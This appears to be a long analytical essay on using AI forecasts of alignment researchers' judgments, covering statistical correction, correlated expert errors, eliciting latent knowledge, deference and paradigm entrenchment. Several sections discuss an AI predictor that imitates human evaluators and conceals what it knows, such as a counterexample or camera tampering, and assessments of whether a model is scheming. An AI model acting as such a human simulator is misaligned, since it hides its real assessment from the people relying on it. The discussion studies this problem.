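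Ye and Yoganarasimhan also used the forecasts to decide how many people to ask each question. If questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the number of people polled on each should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after using the model. With 80 experts and two questions whose remaining variances are 0.09 and 0.25, 30 experts should be asked the first and 50 the second. They used past surveys to predict a new question's remaining variance from its wording. This raised the total reduction in error to 11.4% and 10.5%. A bad prediction of the remaining variance wastes some experts' time but doesn't bias the result.

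A model may also forecast well and still not help here. If it correctly predicts that 70% of researchers will approve a definition but can't tell which ones, it gives everyone the same forecast, which is the case in the third row of the table. The organisers can still use this skill by applying the method to questions instead of people. The panel would vote on 30 of 330 definitions, chosen at random, and the model would forecast all 330. The correction then gives a better estimate of how many of the 330 the panel would approve, but it doesn't show which individual forecasts are wrong.

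### Errors about opinion and errors in opinion

The correction depends on the polled researchers being a fair sample. If only one in ten researchers replies, the average error among those who reply may differ from the average among the rest, and the calculation won't show this. Wei and Zhu state that the method makes an estimate more precise but doesn't make a sample representative.

Training the model on the polled answers causes a different problem, because a model that had memorised all thirty would show no errors on them. The correction would then be zero, however badly the model predicted the other 300. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to use the same answers for both training and correction. For example, the organisers could train the model on 24 of the thirty, measure its errors on the other six, and repeat with a different six held out each time until all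 thirty had been used for testing.

Even when the method works as intended, it estimates what researchers think. Angelopoulos and colleagues designed it for data such as protein structures, where the scarce measurements are of the thing the scientist wants to know about, but here they are researchers' opinions. If researchers have all overlooked the same flaw in a definition, their answers to the poll will contain the mistake, and correcting the forecasts towards those answers will reproduce it with a smaller standard error.

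## How far experts' agreement is evidence of the answer

A user who infers that shutdown instructability is acceptable from a forecast that most of the twelve researchers would call it acceptable is assuming that the forecast is accurate, that the researchers are reliable on this question, and that they don't all make the same mistakes. The researchers can only be reliable on the question if it has a correct answer.

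### The accuracy of a surrogate answer

Suppose that panel verdicts are right 75% of the time, that forecasts match the verdict 90% of the time, and that the forecaster's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. On a yes-or-no question, the surrogate answer is right if forecaster and panel are both right, and also if both are wrong, because the two mistakes cancel out:

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70.

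Suppose a panel answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, and a forecaster matches the panel 90% of the time, whether or not the panel is right. The forecaster would then give the right answer 70% of the time. A perfect forecaster would raise this only to 75%, while keeping the same forecaster and raising the panel's accuracy to 85% would raise it to 78%. With the original panel, a forecaster who matches it 60% of the time, about the top score on TASTE, would give the right answer 55% of the time.

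The result also depends on which votes the forecaster mispredicts. The surrogate answer is right 85% of the time if all the mispredictions are on questions the panel gets wrong, but only 65% of the time if they are all on questions the panel gets right. The 85% case could arise if a model's own view of a question influences its forecast and is better than the panel's. Training the model to predict votes more accurately would then make its answers worse, because a perfect forecast is right only 75% of the time.

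Nobody knows how often alignment researchers are right when they agree on a conceptual question. Researchers could estimate this by checking old opinions on questions that have since become testable, but those questions may have been easier than the ones that remain.

### The effective number of experts

The usual argument for trusting a majority comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are each right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, if 31 researchers are each right 65% of the time, the majority is right about 96% of the time.

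Correlated errors weaken this effect. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n errors has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

This is the variance one would get from a smaller number of independent experts, the effective number:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 30 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent experts is 30/9.7, or about three. This number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 3.3 here, so asking 300 experts instead of 30 raises it by only about 0.2. Halving the correlation would raise it to 5.6 for 30 experts. At a correlation of 0.3, a survey of 4,000 researchers can therefore measure the field's opinion to within a percentage point but provide only about as much evidence about the truth as three independent opinions.

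The best measurements of how far agreement is evidence of the answer come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

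Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on tasks like these, but Kohli treats the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer. A mistake that most of them make therefore counts as correct, so the estimate leaves out the kind of error that matters most for a panel of experts.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. On one dataset their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. This gave them an effective number of about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93% of the time, slightly more often than that of a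 mixed group of eleven models with an effective number of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. A few excellent researchers who tend to make the same mistakes could still be a better panel than a diverse group of weaker ones.

Both studies could calculate correlations because they had an answer key. On a conceptual question, nobody can tell how much of the researchers' agreement comes from shared insight and how much from shared error, so the figure of 0.3 is only an illustration.

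### Common causes of error

The twelve researchers on the shutdown panel work alone, which keeps them from copying one another but doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never interact can still have correlated errors if the same things influence them, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods. The researchers all read the same papers before voting, so if those papers omit an important objection, most of the panel may miss it.

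Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the members of many expert panels share one body of evidence, and that their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. Adding experts then shows more reliably what the evidence suggests, but this doesn't help if the evidence is misleading.

For example, suppose that the available arguments favor the right answer on 80% of questions, and that each expert is right 85% of the time on those. On the other 20%, the arguments are misleading, and each expert is right only 30% of the time. Each expert is right 74% of the time overall. A very large panel would get nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second wrong, so its accuracy would level off at 80%. The correlation between experts' errors would be about 0.25, even though no expert has influenced another.

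Considering each type of question separately makes the experts' errors independent, but it doesn't restore Condorcet's result for the misleading questions. Experts are right less than half the time on those, so the theorem works in reverse and a larger majority is more reliably wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Conditions specific enough to make errors independent usually include some in which the voters aren't competent.

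### Systematic errors in alignment research

Alignment may have an unusually large share of misleading questions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that alignment involves many tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an honesty test on a weak model shows about a more capable one. Developers can't find out by putting the stronger model somewhere it could do serious harm and watching what happens.

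Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Belief in it was widespread despite a lack of supporting evidence, so a forecast of physicists' opinions in 1880 would have given a confident but wrong answer about whether it existed. Experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity eventually changed physicists' minds. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works less well in alignment, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This is a strong reason for caution about forecasts that feed directly into deployment decisions. It is a weaker reason for caution when forecasts are used to choose which definition of corrigibility to study, since researchers can change their minds later fairly easily.

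Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine results. In their example, AI agents write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. All ten might depend on the same theory of how models behave. If a reader treats them as independent, the resulting safety assessment will be overconfident even if every paper is correct about what it measured.

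Treating papers that rely on the same theory as independent evidence can cause a large error. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and that each paper would halve the odds if it were independent of the others. Ten such papers would lower the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers are not evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 10% (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001), a hundred times higher.

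Surrogate queries could add to this problem. A developer might ask whether experts would accept each of the ten papers and receive ten forecasts of 0.9. These would all come from one forecaster with one idea of how the same experts think, so they are far from ten separate endorsements. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to the AI agents, the human reviewers and the research process, and an assessment built on forecasts would have all three sources.

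They give reasons to expect a problem, but they don't show how big it is because they don't measure how often alignment researchers are wrong or how strongly those researchers' errors correlate.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

So far the predictor has only needed information about what the experts think. A capable predictor might also have information that the experts lack, and its forecast of their verdict would leave that information out.

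*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted footage looks best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen. To predict that footage correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The problem is to train it to report the tampering when people ask whether the diamond is safe.

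Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different systems would do equally well if trained to report what an AI knows on easy cases, where people know the answer. The direct translator puts what the AI represents into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the evidence. If the AI represents that a diamond is gone from a vault but the video still shows it, the translator says that the diamond is gone and the simulator says that it is there. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If the training data contains human mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

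A human simulator is a failure for a direct query, because the user thinks they are getting the model's best assessment of the definition but receives a prediction of what people would say about it. With a surrogate query, the user openly asks for that prediction. Suppose a predictor has worked out a counterexample to shutdown instructability that no researcher on the panel would find in four hours. Its honest answer to the surrogate query could still be 0.9, which would not reveal the counterexample.

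### The impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. A system is robustly capable if it does as well as possible on the training objective under every change in conditions considered in training.

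One of their examples is a model that learns to say whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. The model could learn to report whether the code works, or to report what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about cases like this:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator and is therefore dishonest.
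- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable on the training conditions.

The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It covers only methods that are indifferent between honest systems and equally successful simulators, so it wouldn't apply to a method that favoured honest systems, or to one that used interpretability to reward a system for what happens inside it. The proofs also assume that people and the AI system divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. "Is this definition adequate?" may not meet these assumptions. Relaxing them would probably make the problem harder, because it is hard to say what an honest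 answer would be if the system has no concept that corresponds to "adequate".

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as the Scientist AI. Its training differs from the training in their examples because no evaluator grades its answers about latent claims, but a similar ambiguity could arise. Two versions of the Predictor might explain all the recorded statements about equally well but give different answers about which statements are true.

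Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves the problem. The Predictor has to express its latent variables in natural language, and the statements in its explanations have to contribute to accurate predictions. Both requirements help, but its network could still contain information that it never puts into words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that the remaining failure is tolerable because, with enough data and computation, people could trust any claim that the system makes with high confidence, even if it left some of its information unstated.

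When asked what was most likely to go wrong, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. This would be a serious problem for conceptual questions. If "the definition is adequate" came to mean "experts would call the definition adequate", a direct query about adequacy would return a prediction of what experts would say, and the user wouldn't notice.

### When to defer to an expert

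If the direct and surrogate answers differ, the user has to decide which to rely on. Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), distinguishes two reasons to defer to someone. A database expert has more evidence than you do, while an analyst expert is better at working out what the evidence supports. They call for different kinds of deference. If a database expert has all your evidence and more, and reasons sensibly, you can simply adopt her probability. An analyst expert may lack something that you know, so you should adopt the probability she would have if she knew it too. If E is your extra evidence, the rule is

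C(X | E, and the expert's probability for X given E is x) = x,

where C is your own probability.

The Predictor would have read far more than any researcher, so the panel can't be a database expert relative to it. The researchers might still be better at weighing conceptual arguments. Present models sometimes weigh them badly, as the untrained judge did when it overrated weak critiques. If the researchers are better at this, the Predictor should defer to what they would think if they had its evidence. Suppose they would give the definition a 90% chance of being adequate without seeing the counterexample, and a 30% chance after seeing it. By Hall's distinction, the Predictor should use 30%, but the ordinary surrogate query reflects the 90%. Forecasting what experts would conclude with more information is an attempt to fix this.

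If the Predictor has more evidence and also weighs it at least as well, its user has no reason to prefer the surrogate answer. The direct answer already takes the panel into account:

P(adequate) = P(adequate | approve) × P(approve) + P(adequate | reject) × P(reject).

Suppose that experts approve 90% of adequate definitions and 30% of inadequate ones, and that the Predictor's direct answer is a 0.5 probability that a definition is adequate. Its forecast of approval is then 0.6. Seeing the panel approve would raise its direct answer to 0.75, and seeing it reject would lower the answer to 0.125. Weighted by their probabilities before the vote, these two possible answers average 0.5. The Predictor would get new evidence from a real vote but gets none from its own forecast of the vote, so averaging that forecast with its direct answer would only make the result worse.

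This assumes that the direct answer is honest and well calibrated. A user who doubts that needs another way to decide whom to trust. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's opinions than your own. They prove that this preference is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

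Dorst and colleagues' proposal is meant for experts who aren't certain that their own opinions deserve deference, which surely includes most alignment researchers. A simpler rule, Reflection, tells you to adopt whatever probabilities the expert turns out to have. Dorst and colleagues explain that you can't follow Reflection consistently if you think the expert might have such doubts. Once you suppose that the expert holds particular opinions, you must be certain that the expert holds them, while the expert isn't certain that they are the right ones to follow.

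A popular replacement, New Reflection, is too weak. It tells you to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues describe two possibilities, a and b, and a supposed expert who gives a 20% chance to whichever is true. You can satisfy New Reflection while knowing that this expert always favours the wrong one. You wouldn't want this expert to place your bets, so by Dorst and colleagues' test you don't defer to the expert.

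People can also defer to experts on some questions and not others. For example, a user might defer to alignment researchers on whether a proof applies to a real system but not on whether corrigibility should allow harmless manipulation.

You can trust an expert more than yourself and still use what you know. In an example from *Local Trust*, Alice is clearly a better weather forecaster than you and gives a 75% chance of rain. Your best estimate after hearing this is 70%, because you still give your own information some weight. A user who has a reason to doubt the panel's verdict on a particular definition can adjust the forecast in the same way.

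### Gaps between the direct and surrogate answers

A difference between the two numbers doesn't by itself show that the Predictor disagrees with the experts, because they are probabilities of different things. With the approval rates used above, the surrogate answer should be

0.3 + 0.6 × (direct answer).

A direct answer of 0.3 therefore goes with a surrogate answer of 0.48. Suppose the direct answer is still 0.3, but the Predictor forecasts approval at 0.85. If experts would still approve the definition 90% of the time if it were adequate, this forecast implies about an 83% chance that they would approve it even if it were inadequate, compared with the usual 30%. The definition probably has an appeal unrelated to its quality, or a flaw that is hard to spot.

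A gap in the other direction might mean that the definition is good but unfamiliar. Either gap could also arise because the Predictor applies a stricter standard for "adequate" than the panel does, or has too little information about these researchers.

The best response is to ask the Predictor for the reason behind the gap. If it can give a counterexample, the user can show it to the researchers, who can judge it without trusting the Predictor. If it can't, the user has one number that nobody can check and another that may include the experts' mistakes. When wrongly approving something would be dangerous, the lower number is the safer guide.

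The absence of a gap between the Predictor's direct answers and its forecasts of experts' judgments is also ambiguous. The direct answers may reflect a conclusion that the experts are right, or they may have become forecasts of what people say. To tell which, developers could test the Predictor on questions that most experts get wrong, and whose answers the developers know but have kept out of the training data. An honest Predictor with good enough evidence should sometimes disagree with the experts on these questions, while a human simulator would repeat their mistakes. Passing this test would be encouraging, but Friedl and colleagues' second result would still apply to harder questions.

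### Choosing the proposal with the highest forecast

A forecast that works well on a typical proposal can mislead when someone uses it to pick the best of many. Take the developer with 5,000 variants of a definition. Suppose each variant's score is the sum of its true quality, the experts' error about it and the forecaster's error about the experts. Suppose also that these vary independently in bell curves, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the highest of 5,000 will be about 5.5 above the average. On average, this breaks down as follows:

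| Part of the winning score | Amount above average |
|---|---|
| True quality | 2.45 |
| Experts' error | 2.45 |
| Forecaster's error | 0.6 |

The errors average zero across all 5,000 variants, but the winner probably scored highest partly because of large errors in its favour. Selection still helped, since the winner is much better than a typical variant. But it is less than half as good as its score suggests, which matters if the developer needs a definition good enough to rely on.

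Experts' approval is weaker evidence that a proposal is adequate if adequate proposals are rare. Suppose only 10 of the 5,000 variants are adequate, and experts would approve nine of those and 1% of the inadequate ones. Even with perfect forecasts of the experts' judgments, 59 variants would pass and only nine of them (15%) would be adequate, although the experts would be right about nearly 99% of all the variants.

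Whether a convincing alignment proposal is likely to be good depends on how it was produced. A researcher who is trying to solve the problem usually produces something that looks good because parts of it are good. A search for the highest predicted approval selects for approval whether or not the proposal is good, and training a model to maximise predicted approval would select for it far more strongly than choosing from 5,000 variants. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors left after such training to be mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some people go further and argue that almost any convincing alignment proposal will be bad, because there are vastly more ways to look good than to look good and be good. But the same argument would imply that almost all convincing proposals by humans are worthless, which they aren't.

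The most promising reply is that fooling people gets harder as they look more carefully. Writing something persuasive may be easier than writing something correct when the evaluation lasts ten minutes, but doing good work may become easier when well-informed critics spend weeks looking for flaws. If such an evaluation lowered the approval rate for inadequate variants from 1% to 0.1%, about 14 variants would pass and nine of them (64%) would be adequate. Evaluators can also be strict, because a developer who loses a few good variants can generate more.

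This reply supports holding a long evaluation more than forecasting one. If the developer only forecasts what a long evaluation would conclude, the search will still favour variants that the forecast overrates. Sending the top twenty to a real panel exposes most of those errors, but not the mistakes that the panel and its critics share. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better judges and structured discussion will be enough for the hardest tasks. They suggest experiments on problems that specialists can check easily but other people can't. Non-specialists could evaluate proposed solutions with help from critics, and specialists could then count how many bad ones they accepted.

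## How forecasts of experts can entrench current paradigms

Forecasts of expert opinion entrench the currently dominant research assumptions when they reproduce those assumptions and thereby strengthen them. When a whole panel of experts shares a mistake, the correction often has to come from someone who kept working on an approach the panel disliked. Such corrections could become rarer if funders and employers use the forecasts to decide who gets to keep working.

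### The loop

Suppose someone writes a definition of corrigibility in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by the maps between them. Earlier definitions by Soares and colleagues and by Carey and Everitt used utility functions. A predictor's record would contain many researchers' judgments of definitions like those, but almost none of definitions in category theory. Its forecast would therefore rest on the standards used in those past judgments, such as which theorems about expected utility a definition supports.

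Suppose the forecast gives a category-theoretic project a 10% chance of the panel's approval. A funder with 200 applications drops the project, a lab hires someone else, and engineers design their system around a utility-based definition. A few years later, the utility-based approach has more papers, more researchers and working code, while the category-theoretic approach has nothing new. The next predictor learns from that record, so its low forecast for the category-theoretic approach will look even better supported.

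Every forecast in this story could be accurate. Suppose the two approaches are equally good, but researchers submit four established proposals for every unfamiliar one, and experts would approve 60% of the established proposals and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. If a funder follows perfect forecasts of those judgments, and every funded project leads to the same number of new proposals, the odds in favour of the established approach after t rounds are

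4 × 1.5^t.

The dominant approach's share rises from 80% to 86% after one round, 93% after three and 97% after five, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything about which approach is better. Real fields have some protection against this, because established approaches run out of easy results and newcomers bring in ideas from elsewhere.

### Experts, vocabulary and date

The forecast for the category-theoretic definition depends partly on whose votes are being forecast. If most of the twelve shutdown researchers know utility theory and few know category theory, a forecast of their vote is partly a forecast of whether they can follow the notation. Replacing half of them with category theorists would fix that, but the replacements might not know why earlier definitions failed.

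Models may also rely on an author's status. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that language models reviewing papers favoured highly ranked institutions and gave higher ratings to authors with more seniority or a stronger publication history. An outsider with a new formalism may have none of these advantages. The models were giving their own ratings, not predicting other people's, but leaving the author's name out of the query is still a sensible precaution.

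The wording of a question can also build in an assumption. The query about shutdown instructability was whether an agent may manipulate its overseer "as long as the overseer still benefits on balance", which assumes that the definition has a measure of benefit. If the category-theoretic definition has no such measure, experts may reject the definition because the question doesn't fit it.

Unfamiliar notation is also harder to read. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared human reviews of 1,441 machine learning papers with reviews by GPT-5-mini. The human reviews put more emphasis on novelty and clarity, and the model's reviews on empirical rigour and implementation. Human experts might therefore like the new definition's originality but dislike its obscurity. If a model forecasting their judgments used its own standards instead of theirs, its forecast would criticise the lack of experiments.

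To measure the effect of notation, one can translate the definition into utilities and probabilities and ask for another forecast. If the forecast rises from 0.1 to 0.5, notation explains most of the low score. Some ideas can't be expressed in those terms, though, and they may be the ones that needed a new formalism.

Finally, a forecast of opinion in 2027 gives researchers little time to learn category theory. Moving the date to 2035 helps only if the predictor can foresee how opinion will change, and a model trained on old text may just extend past trends. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on text published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers cast doubt on a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. A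 forecast of alignment researchers' judgments in 2035 could likewise repeat the views researchers hold today.

### Deaths of eminent scientists

The best evidence on how fields resist new approaches comes from ordinary science and doesn't involve forecasting models. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, identified by article topic, with 31,142 similar subfields associated with eminent scientists who were still alive.

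After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the extra work fully offset the decline. Most of this extra work came from people who had done little or nothing in the subfield before, and it was disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The newcomers worked on the subfield's mainstream questions but used more recent ideas and mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's work.

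Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals, so they can't have kept many people out directly. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. If researchers avoid a field because they expect a poor reception, a forecast of 0.1 would give them a more precise version of that expectation before they had written anything.

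The study is weaker evidence about paradigm shifts, because the newcomers' papers didn't generally overturn what the subfield believed. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept paradigm-shifting ideas more slowly than novices. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, since their new work replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Gatekeeping might also benefit a young field, possibly including alignment, by letting people build on shared assumptions.

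### Scores for novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested expert judgment more directly in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They worked with a US medical school that was awarding grants for research on endocrine-related disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring.

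A librarian assigned standard medical keywords to every proposal. Boudreau and colleagues then measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text, they found that going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64), or about one standard deviation of all scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. At low levels of novelty, a little more novelty raised scores.

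This fits one result from TASTE, where Fable 5's ratings of a proposal's novelty correlated positively with researchers' preferences. Alignment researchers may like moderately new experiments and still dislike a definition in a formalism they have never used.

Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest proposals scored about one point lower than the most distant. But Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that the novelty penalty depended on this distance. Replacing shutdown specialists with researchers from other fields might therefore raise scores for every definition without reducing the unfamiliar one's disadvantage.

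Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals really have worse prospects on average. Their experiment studied expert review, and it is relevant to forecasts only because an accurate forecast of these evaluators' judgments would include the same penalty for novelty.

### AI tools and the range of research

Studies of AI in science disagree about whether it narrows research. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million natural science papers, about 311,000 of which used AI. They represented papers as points in a space where similar papers are close together, and measured how widely batches of papers spread. Batches of papers that used AI spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers, and AI use was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. But scientists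 who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't.

Most of the tools were older machine learning methods, and the study did not examine forecasts of opinion. But Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, and that this had little to do with a topic's popularity, impact or funding priority. A predictor of expert opinion would also work best where it had the most data, which is on researchers who follow established approaches.

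AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had the opposite effect. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold gave researchers usable information about neglected proteins. A surrogate query wouldn't do that for a neglected definition, but a good direct query might, so direct queries seem less likely than surrogate queries to narrow the field.

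### The lock-in hypothesis

The evidence closest to forecasting concerns chatbots that learn people's beliefs and repeat them back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a model in which an AI system and a group of people all estimate the same quantity and keep receiving new evidence. The AI combines the people's beliefs and reports the result, which they treat as independent evidence even though it already includes their own views. The AI then learns from their updated beliefs and counts the same evidence again.

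Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI's, where 1 means taking it at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group has zero probability of converging on the truth. Old evidence gets counted so many times that new evidence stops mattering. With twelve researchers and one forecaster, trust of 0.3 in each direction is enough, since 12 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.08. Trust of 0.25 gives 0.75, and beliefs converge on the truth.

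This result depends on double counting, so it wouldn't apply to researchers who recognise a forecast as a summary of their own opinions and give it no weight as evidence. The Scientist AI's Predictor might also avoid the error if its records included which researchers had seen earlier forecasts, because it could then attribute some of their agreement to those forecasts. The funding loop would continue in either case.

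Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that could see all their beliefs. On four controversial topics from Reddit, the group converged on one extreme view. The simulations introduced no new evidence, however, and copies of one model may agree more easily than people do.

Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence in real-world data. They examined 837,989 conversations between people and OpenAI's models for changes in the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. The trend turned downward when new versions of the models replaced old ones, but only two of six measures showed a statistically significant effect after the researchers controlled for differences between users. They call the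 evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops.

They suggest that science could develop such a loop if authors and reviewers both rely on language models. Some of these conditions already exist. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after feedback from a language model.

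### Replies to the worry

Surveys have the same bias in the standards researchers use to judge answers. But a surveyed researcher can study the category-theoretic definition and come to like it, while a forecaster has to guess whether that would happen.

Surveys and panels of experts also differ in their verdicts, which gives unusual work more chances of being funded. Suppose five funders each use their own panel, and every panel independently has a 20% chance of approving the definition. The chance that at least one approves it is 67%. If all five instead use the same forecaster and fund only proposals with a forecast above 0.5, none of them will fund the definition.

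Asking about later opinion doesn't fully avoid entrenchment, because later opinion depends partly on what gets funded now. Researchers in 2035 may reject the category-theoretic definition because nobody developed it in the meantime. A better query would ask how they would judge it if three people had worked on it for two years. A predictor might give 0.1 without that condition and 0.4 with it, and a funder should care more about the 0.4.

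The most serious reply is that established standards may have become established because they work. Most unfamiliar proposals are probably worse, and a funder who ignored expert opinion would waste a lot of money. This reply is more reassuring the more thoroughly the standards have been tested. Experiments have tested physicists' standards many times, but have rarely tested standards for judging definitions of corrigibility. Past changes of opinion offer a way to test all three replies.

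### Back-testing on past changes of opinion

To run a back-test, researchers could train a model only on text from before 2020, have it forecast what alignment researchers would think in 2025, and compare the forecasts with what they did think. Someone would have to write the questions using only the 2019 literature. Otherwise many questions would be about topics that became important later, which would give away the answers.

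Forecasts need separate scores for questions where opinion changed and questions where it didn't. Suppose opinion changed on 20 of 100 questions. A forecaster who always predicts no change is right 80% of the time but misses every change. A model that catches 10 of the 20 changes and gets 68 of the other 80 questions right scores only 78% overall, but is far more useful to someone worried about entrenchment. The model's 50% hit rate on changes would be a rough estimate, because with only 20 changes its standard error is about 11 percentage points.

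The back-test could also check whether the 2019 standards identified good ideas. If researchers later came to value 20% of the ideas that scored well by those standards and 2% of the ideas that scored badly, the standards probably tracked some real merit. The test would still underrate ideas that nobody developed because they had scored badly, and researchers' later opinions could also be wrong.

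The hard part is keeping later knowledge out of the model. Telling a current model to ignore everything after 2019 doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to do this kept an advantage on questions about events before their real training cutoff, even when their written reasoning appeared to comply. Later knowledge can also leak into a model trained on old text. *SciTBERT* (2026) explains that a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads, can reveal which terms later became common if developers built it from recent text.

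Some alternatives cost less than training from scratch. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains an existing model to use only information from before a given date, and rewards good predictions only once the model has stopped making claims based on later knowledge. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates how much leakage has improved a model's score and subtracts that amount. However, an adjusted average score would not show which individual forecasts were contaminated, which matters when only 20 questions are of interest.

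Talkie, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text, shows that people can build fairly large models from old text alone. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when judged by the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, but were much worse than commercial models at writing answers. A back-test needs only probabilities, so this weakness is tolerable.

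*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) suggests showing a historical model "future" events and seeing how it reacts. An alignment back-test could give the 2019 model the new arguments and experiments of the next five years, with researchers' opinions of them removed. If its forecasts improved a lot, the model could already predict how researchers respond to arguments, but not which arguments would appear. Such a model could help evaluate a definition that already exists, such as the category-theoretic one.

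### Ought's 2020 competition

People have tried to forecast changes in researchers' views before. In 2020, Ought ran a competition, *Amplify Rohin's Prediction on AGI Researchers*, on when a majority of leading artificial general intelligence researchers would agree with safety concerns. To count as agreeing, a researcher had to understand the safety community's main concerns and think that at least one of them needed solving before anyone built superintelligent AI.

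Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, spent about half an hour on an initial forecast. He gave a 0.1% chance that a majority already agreed and a 35% chance that a majority would agree only after 2100 or never. Participants tried to change his mind and to predict his updated forecast. Several argued that agreement was already more common than he thought. After reading the comments, Shah raised his probabilities to 3% and 40%.

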